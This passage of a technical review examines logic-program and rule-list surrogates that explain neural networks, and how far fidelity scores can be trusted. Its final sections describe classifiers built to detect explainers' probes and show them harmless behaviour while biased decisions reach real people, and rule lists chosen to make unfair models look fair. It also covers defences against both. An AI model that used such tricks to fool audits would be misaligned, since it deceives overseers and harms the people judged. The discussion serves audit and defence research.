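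In *Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines Using Relevance Information*, Srinivasan, Vig and Bain (2018) avoid this by taking neighbours from the training data. A molecule is a neighbour if its description differs from the query's in at most five features, or at most ten in a second version. All neighbours count equally, and the network's outputs serve as their labels.

The explanation is a single clause whose conditions are features that are true of the query. A search looks for the clause with the highest fidelity on the neighbours. An optional step groups the conditions under newly invented predicates, which changes how the clause reads but not what it derives. For the query 0110, only b and c could be conditions, unless "d is 0" were itself a feature. Without that feature, the best clause would be `out :- b, c.`, which is wrong on 0111.

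On seven datasets about the effects of chemicals and drugs, the clauses averaged one to three conditions and had a fidelity of 0.87 to 0.99, although the networks had thousands of inputs. But the neighbourhoods averaged only 3 to 19 molecules, and each clause was scored on the same molecules used to choose it. If all the neighbours have the query's class, any feature they share with the query makes a perfect rule. On one dataset about mutations, raising the limit from five differences to ten increased the average number of neighbours from 5 to 20, while the average clause grew from one condition to two and fidelity fell from 0.99 to 0.96.

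### Queries to a local tree

ReasonX, by State and colleagues, lets users ask questions about a fitted decision-tree surrogate. It translates each path of the tree into linear constraints and passes them to a constraint logic program, along with any constraints the user adds. Suppose a tree gives class 0 if x₁ + x₂ < 5 and class 1 otherwise, and the query is (2, 2). A user who cannot change x₁ can ask for the class 1 inputs with x₁ = 2. These inputs have x₂ ≥ 3, and the nearest to the query is (2, 3). The user can also leave a feature's value unspecified, so that the query covers a set of inputs.

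For local surrogates, State and colleagues keep all categorical and ordinal features fixed and sample 10,000 inputs in which each continuous feature stays within one standard deviation of its value in the query. The explanations therefore treat the fixed features as unchangeable, however much they influence the black box.

Experiments on five credit datasets, with boosted trees as the black box, show that a theory can have high fidelity and still be uninformative. On German credit data, local trees of depth three had 95.2% fidelity but gave a contrastive rule (one for the opposite class) for only 65% of queries. State and colleagues attribute the missing rules to neighbourhoods that are too narrow to reach the decision boundary, so that a tree with a single leaf fits them perfectly.

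When a contrastive rule does exist, ReasonX can check it against the black box by sampling new inputs from the region the rule describes and counting how often the black box gives the predicted class. It can do this only if the rule fixes the categorical and ordinal features and bounds the continuous ones. This check would expose the kind of failure that affected LORE's counterfactuals.

### Why one query can have several rules

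Running the same method twice on the same query may give different rules. Even in the four-input network, which has no randomness and only a few neighbours, the rule for 0110 depends on several choices.

The learned rule can depend on which neighbours are sampled. Suppose a learner sees the query and ten random draws from its four neighbours, and returns the shortest rule that fits. If the draws miss 0111, the learner has no evidence that d matters and returns `out :- b, c.`. Similarly, missing 0010 removes b from the rule, and missing 0100 removes c. The chance of missing at least one of these three neighbours is about 17% with ten draws and about 1% with twenty.

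LIME's perturbation for text only deletes words that are present. For the input 0110, it can switch off b and c but cannot switch on a or d. However large the sample is, the fitted rule is `out :- b, c.`, so a reader never learns that switching on d could have changed the output.

A radius of two flips around the query covers eleven inputs. The best single rule on them is `out :- a.`, which is right on ten but wrong at the query. If the rule must be right at the query, the best score is eight out of eleven, reached by `out :- b, c, not d.` and the three rules made by dropping one of its conditions. Flipping `b`, `c` or `d` alone changes the output at the query, but a preference for short rules eliminates the only one of these four rules that includes all three. If two rules are allowed, `out :- a.` and `out :- b, c, not d.` together match all eleven inputs.

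Guidotti and colleagues measured the effect of random sampling by explaining each query ten times. They compared the features in the resulting rules with the Jaccard coefficient, the number of features that two rules share divided by the number that appear in either. These are the averages for neural networks, with anchors (single rules chosen for high precision) as the alternative:

| Data | LORE | Anchors |
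|---|---|---|
| Credit | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Reoffending | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Income | 0.81 | 0.65 |

For comparison, a rule with three features and a rule with only two of those three have a coefficient of 0.67. The measure ignores thresholds, so it counts "age up to 25" and "age above 40" as identical and may understate how much the rules vary.

LORE addresses this by sampling more densely near the decision boundary, and its coefficients are higher than those of anchors for every dataset and black box that Guidotti and colleagues report. They also tried other distance measures and found little difference in average fidelity and size. This suggests that the choice of measure has little effect on overall quality, but two measures with the same average scores could still give different rules for a particular query.

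More sampling cannot settle ties between rules that fit equally well. Srinivasan and colleagues break such ties with an expert's ranking of chemical concepts by relevance to the task. The ranking affected the choice of explanation for about 80% of queries on the two datasets with the most detailed rankings, and for 24% to 38% on the four datasets about Alzheimer's drugs. For those queries, the network's outputs on the neighbours did not determine the explanation. An expert's preference makes the choice less arbitrary and probably easier to understand, but it adds information about chemistry, not about the network.

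## Global and local theories compared on the same networks

TREPAN, LORE and LIME-Aleph use different learners on different data, so comparing their results does not show what a theory gains or loses by being local. Fossemò and colleagues (2026) fit both kinds of theory to the same networks with the same learner, ILASP. In 2020, some of them had used ILASP to fit global and local theories to support vector machines. In *Using Inductive Logic Programming to globally approximate Neural Networks for preference learning*, Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2022) fitted only global theories to neural networks, and reported that these did not approximate the networks very well. The 2026 study adds local theories, more settings and a comparison with people's stated food preferences.

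### Recipes, rankings and networks

The recipes are the 100 most popular on GialloZafferano, an Italian cooking website, excluding sweets and pastries. Their features include category (such as starter or first course), cost, difficulty, preparation time, ingredients and cooking methods. Each of 54 people ranked 21 of the recipes, giving 210 pairs per person.

The survey software could sort only ten recipes at a time, so each person ranked three overlapping lists of ten. Fossemò and colleagues (2022) convert these lists into pairs. If a list places recipe A above recipe B, they record a preference for A. If two lists order a pair differently, they label it "uncertain". They then infer further preferences from the recorded ones (A above B and B above C gives A above C) and label any pair still without an order "uncertain" too.

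About 17% of the pairs, or roughly 37 of 210, end up as uncertain. Only nine pairs appear in two lists, so at most nine can be direct contradictions. For most of the uncertain pairs, the lists do not determine the order, though the person may well have a clear preference.

For each person, Fossemò and colleagues trained a network on 157 of the pairs and tested it on the other 53. The networks averaged 82.72% accuracy. Because ILASP is slow, they ran the experiments with theories only for the ten people whose networks were most accurate, so the results may not carry over to the other 44.

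A theory in this study is a list of at most five weak constraints, which add costs to a recipe. Each constraint names a feature and may apply to only one category of recipe. The cost is fixed or proportional to the feature's value, and a negative cost is a reward. In preliminary runs, raising the limit from one constraint to five increased fidelity by about 11 to 13%, but the running time grew exponentially. Fossemò and colleagues consider four constraints the best compromise but chose five because they were interested in complex theories.

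### A learned theory in English

This is one of the global theories that Fossemò and colleagues obtained from ILASP, with shorter names and the highest priority level first:

```
:~ dairy(V), first_course. [V@5, V]
:~ stewing(V). [V@4, V]
:~ difficulty(V). [-V@3, V]
:~ meat(V). [-V@2, V]
:~ vegetables(V). [-V@1, V]
```

In English, the theory compares two recipes as follows:

1. Compare the amount of dairy, counting it only in first courses. The recipe with less is better.
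2. If that is equal, the recipe with less stewing is better.
3. If that is equal too, the more difficult recipe is better.
4. After that, more meat is better.
5. Last of all, more vegetables are better.

If the recipes are equal on all five comparisons, the theory outputs "uncertain". A beef stew beats a cheese lasagne at the first comparison, because the lasagne is a first course with dairy and the stew is not. The theory also counts stewing against a recipe, but only in a later comparison, which is not used here.

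A summary that lists only likes and dislikes would miss the order of the levels. It would describe someone who likes vegetables, meat and difficult recipes, and dislikes stewing and dairy in first courses. If the levels were reversed, the summary would be the same, but the recipe with more vegetables would win whenever the amounts of vegetables differed.

The format also makes ties hard to predict. In 2022, Fossemò and colleagues observed that ILASP does badly on uncertain pairs, because two recipes tie only if their costs are equal at every level.

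### Global theories and principal components

ILASP learned the global theories from the network's outputs on 45, 105 or 190 sampled pairs, and the test used 105 other pairs. To save time, Fossemò and colleagues also tried two ways of simplifying the features with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA replaces features with weighted sums of them, called components, and orders these by how much of the variation in the data they capture.

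Indirect PCA uses the components only to choose features. For each of the first n components, it keeps the features whose absolute weights are at least two standard deviations above the average. This keeps 15 of 48 features when n = 8 and 34 when n = 17. ILASP then learns from those features in their original form. Direct PCA instead gives ILASP the components themselves.

The table shows average fidelity, with the time to learn one theory in brackets:

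| Features | 45 pairs | 105 pairs | 190 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.6% (72 s) | 71.6% (6,102 s) | 65.0% (22,211 s) |
| Indirect PCA, n = 8 | 68.2% (64 s) | 73.7% (971 s) | 65.8% (6,802 s) |
| Indirect PCA, n = 17 | 67.7% (69 s) | 71.8% (2,617 s) | 65.6% (12,106 s) |
| Direct PCA, 5 components | 71.0% (2 s) | 71.8% (4 s) | 67.2% (9 s) |
| Direct PCA, 10 components | 70.2% (5 s) | 72.4% (13 s) | 69.3% (25 s) |
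| Direct PCA, 15 components | 69.0% (7 s) | 70.2% (24 s) | 66.9% (50 s) |
| Direct PCA, 20 components | 69.0% (9 s) | 71.1% (31 s) | 65.7% (60 s) |

Direct PCA cuts the running time at 190 pairs from hours to a minute or less, with equal or better fidelity. Its theories are also shorter, averaging 1.3 to 1.9 constraints compared with 3.5 to 5.0 for the others. Fossemò and colleagues attribute the speed to the components forming a simpler set of features. The networks also take principal components as input, 17 for each recipe, which may be another reason theories about components match them well.

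The drawback is that these theories are hard to read. In 2022, Fossemò and colleagues gave the example `:~ value(pc0,V1).[V1@1, V1]`, which means that a lower score on component 0 is better. One can make such a theory readable by listing the features with the largest weights in that component. But this list leaves out the many features with smaller weights, so the reader sees a simplified version of the theory, while the fidelity in the table is that of the full version.

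Direct PCA's advantage over indirect PCA also shrank between the two studies. At 190 pairs, the 2022 figures were 72.1% for direct PCA with ten components and 62.7% for indirect PCA, a gap of 9.4 points. In 2026 the gap is less than four points.

Fossemò and colleagues also ran ILASP on people's choices without using a network. With indirect PCA (n = 8), its theories predicted 77.5% of held-out choices, though learning took about 43 hours per person. Five constraints therefore seem to capture people's choices better than they capture the networks' outputs.

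One reason may be that the global samples can include any of the 100 recipes, while each person's choices concern only the 21 they ranked. If all recipes are equally likely to be sampled, only about 4% of pairs (210 of 4,950) contain two recipes that a given person ranked. The rest contain at least one recipe that was not in the network's training data, so the global theories mostly describe how the network extrapolates.

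### Why fidelity fell with more pairs

In every row of the table, fidelity is three to eight points lower at 190 pairs than at 105, although more examples should normally help. Fossemò and colleagues compared both samples with the networks' training data using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the difference between two distributions, and found that the sample of 105 pairs was more similar to it. They suggest that a network makes more errors on unfamiliar pairs, which gives ILASP less consistent examples, and they attribute the difference between the samples to chance.

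The network's errors do not lower fidelity by themselves, because a surrogate is meant to copy them too. They lower it if their patterns are too complicated for five constraints to capture or differ from the patterns in the test pairs.

The sample sizes suggest that chance could have a large effect. Exactly 45, 105 and 190 pairs can be formed from 10, 15 and 20 recipes, and in 2022 Fossemò and colleagues wrote that they sampled recipes and built pairs from them. If they used every pair, the largest sample contains only 20 different recipes, and a few unusual ones could affect many pairs. The seven rows share the same samples, so they are not seven independent observations. Repeating the experiment with several samples of each size would show whether the fall is more than chance.

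### Local theories

For each of the ten people, Fossemò and colleagues drew 100 pairs of recipes as queries. They made 45, 105 or 190 copies of each query, adding Gaussian noise to the features of both recipes. They then ran the network on the copies and used ILASP to learn a separate theory for each query. The training examples did not include the query itself.

The noise had a standard deviation of 1, 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001. Because the numerical features are standardised, a value of 1 is as large as the typical variation between recipes. The next table gives results with indirect PCA (n = 8). Each cell shows fidelity, the average number of constraints and the time per query:

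| Noise | 45 copies | 105 copies | 190 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.6%, 2.4, 76 s | 65.8%, 2.6, 960 s | too slow to run |
| 0.1 | 83.5%, 1.3, 46 s | 86.1%, 1.4, 192 s | 84.4%, 1.5, 402 s |
| 0.01 | 97.0%, 1.0, 5 s | 96.8%, 1.1, 4 s | 96.5%, 1.1, 8 s |
| 0.001 | 98.0%, 1.0, 4 s | 98.1%, 1.0, 4 s | 98.0%, 1.0, 1,102 s |

Fossemò and colleagues found no reason for the time of 1,102 seconds and treat it as an outlier.

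At a noise level of 1, local theories do no better than global ones. This is expected, since a copy then differs from its query almost as much as two random recipes differ from each other. As the noise decreases, fidelity rises to 98% and the local theories shrink to a single constraint.

Locality may not account for all of this rise, because the noise level also changes the precision of the feature values given to ILASP. ILASP works with whole numbers, so Fossemò and colleagues multiply the values by 10 for noise of 0.1, by 100 for noise of 0.01 and so on, and then round them. At a noise level of 1, two recipes may therefore have identical values for a feature that clearly separates them at 0.001.

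The choice of features matters more for local theories than for global ones. With 105 copies and noise of 0.1, fidelity was 79.9% with all features, 86.1% with the 15 features from indirect PCA at n = 8, and 94.2% with the 34 at n = 17. Fossemò and colleagues explain that local theories need few features, so it helps to remove the minor ones. This explains why using all the features did worst, but not why 34 features did so much better than 15. Removing features cannot improve the best possible score on the training copies, since ILASP could already leave them out. It can only change which theory ILASP picks, and some of these theories happen to do better on the query.

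### When a global theory takes less time

A global theory takes longer to learn than a local one but covers every pair, while each new query needs its own local theory. With indirect PCA (n = 8) and 190 pairs, learning one global theory takes 6,802 seconds, and learning one local theory at a noise level of 0.1 takes 402. Local theories therefore take less time in total only for up to 16 queries. For 105 queries, Fossemò and colleagues calculate that local theories would take 42,170 seconds, or nearly 12 hours, compared with less than two hours for the global theory.

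The break-even point depends heavily on the settings:

| Global theory | Local theory | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect PCA, 45 pairs (64 s) | Noise 0.1, 45 copies (46 s) | 1.4 queries |
| Indirect PCA, 105 pairs (971 s) | Noise 0.1, 105 copies (192 s) | 5.1 queries |
| Indirect PCA, 190 pairs (6,802 s) | Noise 0.1, 190 copies (402 s) | 16.9 queries |
| Indirect PCA, 190 pairs (6,802 s) | Noise 0.01, 190 copies (7.8 s) | 871 queries |
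| Direct PCA, 10 components, 190 pairs (25 s) | Noise 0.1, 190 copies (402 s) | less than 1 query |

Fossemò and colleagues conclude that global approximation is more efficient and local approximation is more effective. But global approximation is not more efficient for users who accept very small neighbourhoods and have fewer than several hundred queries.

### Whether the fidelity figures are comparable

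Each global theory is tested on 105 new pairs, while each local theory is tested only on its own query. The comparison is still useful to someone who wants to know why the network ranked a particular pair as it did, because it shows how often each kind of theory at least gives the right answer for such a pair. At a noise level of 0.1, local theories give the right answer for about 84 to 86% of queries, and global theories for about 65 to 74% of pairs. But the local figure does not show whether the theory would still be right if an ingredient changed.

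A theory can also score well on the query easily when the neighbourhood is very small. At a noise level of 0.001, more than 90% of the copies can have the same label. Suppose the network ranks a stew above a pasta dish, and the stew has more meat, less dairy and a higher difficulty. If the network's output is the same on every copy, then "more meat is better", "less dairy is better" and "more difficult is better" all fit every copy. Each takes one constraint, and the network's outputs give no reason to choose one over another.

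ILASP returned an empty theory for 5 to 10% of queries, mainly when 90 to 95% of the copies were uncertain. Fossemò and colleagues left these queries out of the results because they saw no clear way to test a theory without constraints. But an empty theory can be tested under their own definitions, because it gives every recipe zero penalty and so makes every pair a tie. It is therefore right about nearly all of the copies, and probably about most of the queries.

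Leaving these queries out may have lowered the reported fidelity slightly. If a tenth of the queries are missing and fidelity on the rest is 98.1%, overall fidelity lies between 88.3% (if every empty theory is wrong) and 98.3% (if every one is right). The empty theories would still be useless as explanations, since they mention no features.

The omission also removes many of the ties, which are the hardest pairs for this kind of theory. Local theories seem to miss most of the ties that remain. At the two smallest noise levels, their fidelity is 97 to 98%, but their average recall (the share of the network's cases of a given output that a theory reproduces) is 62 to 68%. If the average weights the three possible outputs equally, a method that gets every preference right and every tie wrong has a recall of 67%.

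The low recall of the global theories casts doubt on their fidelity figures. Their recall is only 35 to 49%, while a theory that always gives the same output has an average recall of 33%. With all features and 190 pairs, recall is 35.5% and fidelity is 65.0%. Both figures can be true only if one output makes up roughly 60% or more of the test pairs. A theory that always gave that output would then match the network almost as often as the learned theories do.

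Another possibility is that the fidelity score is not the plain share of matching outputs. In discussing the networks, Fossemò and colleagues remark that accuracy takes account of true negatives as well as true positives. This would be the case if they scored each of the three outputs as a separate yes-or-no question and averaged the results. A wrong answer then counts as an error on only two of the three questions, so the score is

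1 − (2/3) × (share of pairs on which theory and network disagree).

A score of 65 to 74% would then mean that theory and network agree on only about 47 to 60% of pairs. The local scores of 98% would fall only to 97%. The published figures are not enough to determine which explanation is right, but a table showing how often each of the network's outputs coincides with each of the theory's would be.

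### Comparison with people's stated tastes

The survey also asked people to rate ingredients and cooking methods from 1 to 10. For each learned theory, Fossemò and colleagues build a reference theory with the same features but with signs and priority levels taken from these ratings. Ratings of 5 or more become rewards, and lower ratings become penalties. The taste score is the share of test pairs on which the two theories give the same answer.

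Suppose a learned theory consists of one constraint that penalises browning. If the person rated browning 3, the reference theory also penalises it, and the two theories agree on every pair of recipes. If the person rated it 7, the reference theory rewards browning, and the two theories disagree on every pair in which the recipes differ in browning.

| Theories | Taste score |
|---|---|
| Global, all features | 58–66% |
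| Global, indirect PCA | 61–71% |
| Global, direct PCA | 50–64% |
| Local, noise 0.1 | 61–65% |
| Local, noise 0.001 | 58–60% |

Fossemò and colleagues treat the taste score as a sign of how well a theory generalises, and suggest that its fall at the lowest noise levels may reflect overfitting. The score does not measure fidelity to the network. If a network has learned someone's tastes wrongly, a theory that describes the network correctly should score low. Direct PCA with five components has the highest fidelity in the 45-pair column, 71.0%, but one of the lowest taste scores, 51.5%.

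The score also has two built-in weaknesses. First, it cannot show that a theory omits an important ingredient, because the reference theory contains only the features that the learned theory uses. Second, the formula for priority levels assigns level 6 to a rating of 10 but only level 4 to a rating of 1, so the strongest liking always outranks the strongest dislike in the reference theory.

For theories with a single constraint, the score depends almost entirely on whether that constraint has the right sign, as in the browning example. At a noise level of 0.001, where nearly all theories have one constraint, the score is 58 to 60%, compared with about 50% if the signs were chosen at random. A score this low would be expected if ILASP often selects a feature merely because it separates the two recipes in the query.

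### Whether nearby copies count for more

The local method is meant to favour copies close to the query, but the penalty formula in the paper's main text favours distant ones. The appendix on the ILASP code does not resolve this, because it specifies penalties only for the global theories, where every penalty is 1.

The guide to the published code, *ILASP as post-hoc method in a preference system*, lists files containing the distance between each query and its copies, and says that ILASP's training uses these files. It does not mention any step that turns a large distance into a small penalty.

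The direction of the penalties hardly matters at the smallest noise levels, since one constraint can usually cover almost all of the copies. At noise levels of 0.1 and 1, the copies are more likely to have conflicting labels, and the penalties affect which ones ILASP leaves uncovered. If the penalties do grow with distance, reversing them might improve the local theories at these levels.

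## What agreement with the network does and does not show

People often argue that a surrogate explains a network because it agrees with the network on a sample of inputs. This assumes that the sample represents the inputs people care about, that a trivial theory would agree with the network less often, and that no rival theory agrees equally often but gives a different account. It also assumes that matching the network's outputs shows how the network works. Any of these assumptions can fail, sometimes because someone has deliberately made it fail.

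### How the distribution changes the score

The four-input network outputs 1 when 3a + 2b + 2c − 2d ≥ 3. The theory `out :- a.` is wrong on two of the sixteen inputs, 0110 and 1001, so its fidelity is 87.5% if all inputs are equally likely. If 0110 instead makes up 30% of the inputs in use and the other fifteen share the rest equally, the theory is wrong on 30% + 70%/15 of inputs, and its fidelity falls to 65.3%.

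The ranking of theories changes too. The rule `out :- b, c, not d.` has a fidelity of 62.5% when all inputs are equally likely but 72% under the new distribution, because it agrees with the network on 0110. Its fidelity exceeds that of `out :- a.` once 0110 makes up more than a quarter of the inputs.

In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found a large drop of this kind in California housing data. Eshbaugh trained a network on homes in the middle 80% of the income range and trained a linear surrogate to imitate its outputs. Since the outputs are numbers, Eshbaugh measured agreement by R², the share of the variance in the network's outputs that the surrogate accounts for. R² was about 0.65 in the middle range and in the top tenth, but 0.289 in the bottom tenth. Eshbaugh concludes that the network is highly non-linear in the bottom tenth. However, R² also falls when the outputs in a group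 vary less, so the low figure does not by itself show that the surrogate's errors are larger.

### Agreement that a constant theory also reaches

The network outputs 1 on 1110 and on all four inputs one flip away. In this neighbourhood, the theory `out.`, which always outputs 1, has 100% fidelity, while `out :- a.` has 80%. A reader who knows the size of the neighbourhood can infer from the constant theory that no single flip changes the output. But the theory contains no input variables, so it doesn't explain why the network outputs 1.

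Reporting the fidelity of the best constant theory exposes this problem. If the network gives its most common output on a share m of the inputs, that fidelity is m. A theory with fidelity F then removes a share

(F − m) / (1 − m)

of the constant theory's errors. Within two flips of 1110 there are eleven inputs, and the network outputs 1 on eight of them, so m is 73%. The rule `out :- a.` is right on ten and removes two of the three errors. Within one flip, m is 100% and there are no errors to remove, because the sample contains no contrast to explain.

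A theory can have high overall fidelity and still fail to reproduce a rare output, so it helps to score each output separately. If a network rejects 95% of loan applications, the theory "reject everyone" has 95% fidelity but reproduces none of the approvals, so the average of its scores on the two outputs is 50%. A theory that reproduces 80% of the approvals and 96% of the rejections has only slightly higher fidelity, 95.2%, but its average is 88%. The low recall of the recipe theories raises the same concern.

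A theory may also agree with a network simply because both are often right. Two models that each classify 90% of cases correctly must agree on at least 80%, even if neither was fitted to the other. Comparing the theory with other models trained for the same task is a useful check. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) fitted a logistic regression, with a limit on its unfairness, to a neural network that predicts who earns more than $50,000. The regression agreed with the network on 95% of cases, but it also agreed with three other kinds of model on 93% to 95%, so its high fidelity is little evidence that it captures anything particular to the neural network.

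### Agreement with the network and with the data

Eshbaugh also tested how well surrogates predict the true outcome. On data about medical insurance costs, the R² values were:

| Model | Compared with | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | True costs | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted to the true costs | True costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | True costs | 0.67 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | Network's outputs | 0.92 |

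The linear surrogate matches the network closely but predicts costs less accurately than a linear model trained without the network. Eshbaugh attributes this to the surrogate missing the parts of the network's function that give the network its advantage. That explains why the surrogate predicts worse than the network, but not why it predicts worse than the other linear model.

If both linear models were least-squares fits on the same data, they would differ only by the linear trend in the network's errors. The network leaves 0.13 of the variance in costs unexplained, and a linear trend would have to account for 0.11 of that 0.13 to produce the gap. A linear correction should not be able to remove that much of a well-trained network's error, so the size of the gap may depend partly on how Eshbaugh split the data or fitted the models.

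A theory can agree closely with a network and still be less accurate than a simple rule fitted to the data. For example, if the network is right on 90% of cases and the simple rule is right on 88%, a theory that agrees with the network on 95% of cases may be right on only 85%.

On the housing data, the surrogate's fit to the network did not show where it predicted the true values better or worse than the network. The fit was almost the same in the middle range and the top tenth, but the surrogate's root-mean-square error on the true values was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle range and 0.086 lower in the top tenth.

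A surrogate's low accuracy becomes a problem when readers take the theory as a description of the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) warns business researchers against this. Many models can fit the same data about equally well, so an explanation of one model reflects only one of several possible relationships in the data.

### Different theories with the same score

These two theories for the four-input network both have a fidelity of 93.75% over the sixteen inputs:

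```
out :- a.              out :- a, not d.
out :- b, c, not d.    out :- a, b.
                       out :- a, c.
```

The left-hand theory is wrong only on 1001, and the right-hand one only on 0110. In the network, d matters whether a is 0 or 1, but in the left-hand theory it matters only when a is 0, and in the right-hand theory only when a is 1. The left-hand theory is shorter, but its account of d is no more correct.

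Many models can perform about equally well but compute different functions, which statisticians call the "Rashomon effect". *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines a Rashomon set as all models whose loss is within a relative tolerance of the best observed loss. This definition also applies to surrogates if the loss measures disagreement with the network. Vidal and Ferry see the effect as an opportunity, because people can choose a model that is also simple or fair without losing accuracy. The same freedom also allows someone to choose a misleading surrogate.

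Chance can also make the choice. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, warn that a decision tree fitted to a model's outputs may reflect the particular sample more than the model. They therefore draw more inputs at each node until a new sample would probably lead to the same split. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, extend the idea to other kinds of surrogate, including rule lists. They compare the best candidate with each rival of a different structure and estimate the chance that a new sample would reverse their order. For one rival, keeping this chance below α requires a sample of size

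n > 2z²σ² / d²,

where d is the difference in average loss, σ² is the variance of that difference from input to input, and z is 1.645 for α = 5%.

For two theories that give different outputs on 10% of inputs, the formula requires about 5,400 inputs if their fidelities differ by one percentage point and about 540,000 if they differ by a tenth of a point. If the fidelities are equal, no sample is large enough. Zhou, Xu and Hooker therefore set a maximum sample size and accept the best candidate at that point, which gives up some stability. Limiting the size of the theories helps because it leaves fewer structures to choose from.

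### Same outputs, different workings

Two theories can have perfect fidelity and still depend on different variables. Suppose that a and d have opposite values on every input in use. This leaves eight of the sixteen possible inputs, and on these the network outputs 1 exactly when a is 1. Both `out :- a.` and `out :- not d.` match the network on all eight.

The network's output depends on both a and d. On 1000 it outputs 1, and switching a off or d on changes the output to 0. The first theory omits the effect of d, and the second omits the effect of a. Neither omission lowers the fidelity score, because flipping either a or d alone produces an input outside the region.

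If `a` recorded a person's sex, an organisation could publish `out :- not d.` and truthfully report 100% fidelity. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues cite Lakkaraju and Bastani's work on this danger, in which a high-fidelity surrogate looks harmless because it uses very different features from the black box.

Testing every possible input would rule out both of these theories, but it would not show how the original network computes its outputs, because the network built from the four extracted rules has the same outputs.

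### Classifiers that behave well only when probed

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that hide a bias from these two explanation methods. SHAP is related to LIME and takes its weights from game theory. Both methods run the classifier on perturbed inputs, which often look unlike real data.

Each deceptive classifier contains a biased classifier that uses only a sensitive feature such as race, and a harmless one that ignores it. A random forest learns to tell real inputs from perturbed ones. Inputs it classifies as real go to the biased classifier, and the rest go to the harmless one. Real people therefore receive biased decisions, while the explanation method mostly receives harmless ones.

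The table shows how often the attack removed the sensitive feature from first place in the explanation when the harmless classifier used a single feature:

| Data | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% |

On held-out real data, the classifiers designed to fool LIME matched the output of the biased classifiers in every case. Those designed to fool SHAP matched it in only 75% to 91% of cases, so fooling SHAP also changed some decisions.

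LIME's linear model can be accurate on the perturbed inputs and still mislead, because those inputs come from the wrong distribution. A logic program would not fix this, because ILASP would learn a rule about the harmless feature from the same outputs. Changing LIME's kernel width did not weaken the attack either.

The attack depends on recognising perturbed inputs. Against LIME, it worked well only once the random forest's F1 score exceeded about 0.8. Several defences therefore generate more realistic samples. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, report that three such methods reduce the attack's effect, though one, CLIME, needs discrete data and expert-written constraints.

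Carmichael and Scheirer's own defence compares the classifier's output on each perturbed input with its outputs on the nearest real inputs. The two tend to differ under attack. The test's score measures how much more abnormal the outputs are on perturbed inputs than on real ones. The test detected every attack without false alarms when the threshold was between 0.00 and 0.12 for SHAP, or between 0.11 and 0.12 for LIME. The range for LIME is narrow because an honest classifier on COMPAS scored 0.11 and a deceptive one on the crime data scored 0.12. An auditor examining a single classifier would have trouble choosing the threshold.

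A second algorithm discards the abnormal samples and draws replacements before LIME fits its model. One COMPAS test measured how highly LIME ranks the feature the classifier actually uses. The attack reduced this score from 0.31 to 0.10, and the defence restored it to 0.31.

### Fair-looking rules for unfair models

An organisation can also leave its model unchanged and choose a flattering surrogate. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, automate this with LaundryML, a program that searches for rule lists. In a rule list, the first rule whose conditions hold decides the output. One can translate it into a logic program by adding "not" conditions that stop later rules from applying when an earlier one does. LaundryML minimises

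(1 − β) · disagreement + β · unfairness + λK,

where K is the number of rules, and β and λ set the weight of fairness and brevity. Unfairness is the difference between two groups in the share of people who receive the positive output. Each run produces 50 rule lists, from which the user can pick.

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues chose the rule list with the highest fidelity among those at most half as unfair as the original model, a random forest:

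| Data | Model's unfairness | Rule list's unfairness | Rule list's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

An auditing tool that ranks features by influence placed sex second for the income model but last for its rule list.

LaundryML also produced local explanations for rejected members of the disadvantaged group. With the heaviest weight on fairness, it found a rule list for each of 2,634 people in the income data that matched the model's decision on that person and had zero unfairness among similar people. This is easy to achieve, because the list has to match the model only on the person being explained, so a list that rejects everyone meets both conditions.

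The 2021 study by Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues used four datasets and several kinds of model, including neural networks. Logistic regression surrogates with at most half the unfairness of the original models had fidelity above 92% on income, 96% on bank marketing, 81% on reoffending and 90% on credit default. Fidelity was similar for people outside the group used to fit the surrogates, so testing on a fresh sample would not expose most of them. The credit default result is the least alarming, because the original models' rates of positive outputs differed between groups by only 0.02 to 0.03, compared with 0.24 to 0.28 for reoffending.

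Fidelity limits how far a theory can understate the gap between two groups' rates of positive outputs. The theory's rate for a group can differ from the network's only if the two disagree on members of that group. If the smaller group makes up a share w of the people, the theory can understate the gap by at most (1 − fidelity)/w. When w is one third, a theory with 90% fidelity could understate the gap by up to 0.30, and one with 99% fidelity by up to 0.03.

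Breaking the agreement down by group can expose the deception. Suppose a network approves 50% of men and 30% of women, and there are equally many of each. Two theories with the same fidelity might look like this:

| | Honest theory | Fair-looking theory |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 90% | 90% |
| Men approved | 50% | 40% |
| Women approved | 34% | 40% |
| Network's approvals reproduced, men / women | 90% / 90% | 80% / 100% |
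| Network's rejections turned into approvals, men / women | 10% / 10% | 0% / 14% |

The fair-looking theory removes approvals from men and adds approvals for women, so it shows none of the gap. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, detect this by measuring how much the rates in the last two rows differ between groups. When they halved the unfairness of decision trees fitted to a random forest on the reoffending data, this difference grew fourfold.

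Their method cannot remove the problem entirely, because an imperfect theory built in good faith also understates the gap. If the rates are the same for both groups, the theory's gap equals the network's gap multiplied by the difference between the two rates, which in the table is 0.20 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.16. An auditor therefore has to tolerate some understatement and some divergence, and someone who knows the threshold can exploit that tolerance. For one model that predicts reoffending, with a gap of 0.214, a threshold of 0.2 allowed a surrogate with no gap to escape detection. With a threshold of 0.1, a surrogate that escaped detection still had a gap of at least 0.107. Stricter thresholds let less of the gap be hidden, but they risk flagging theories built in good faith.

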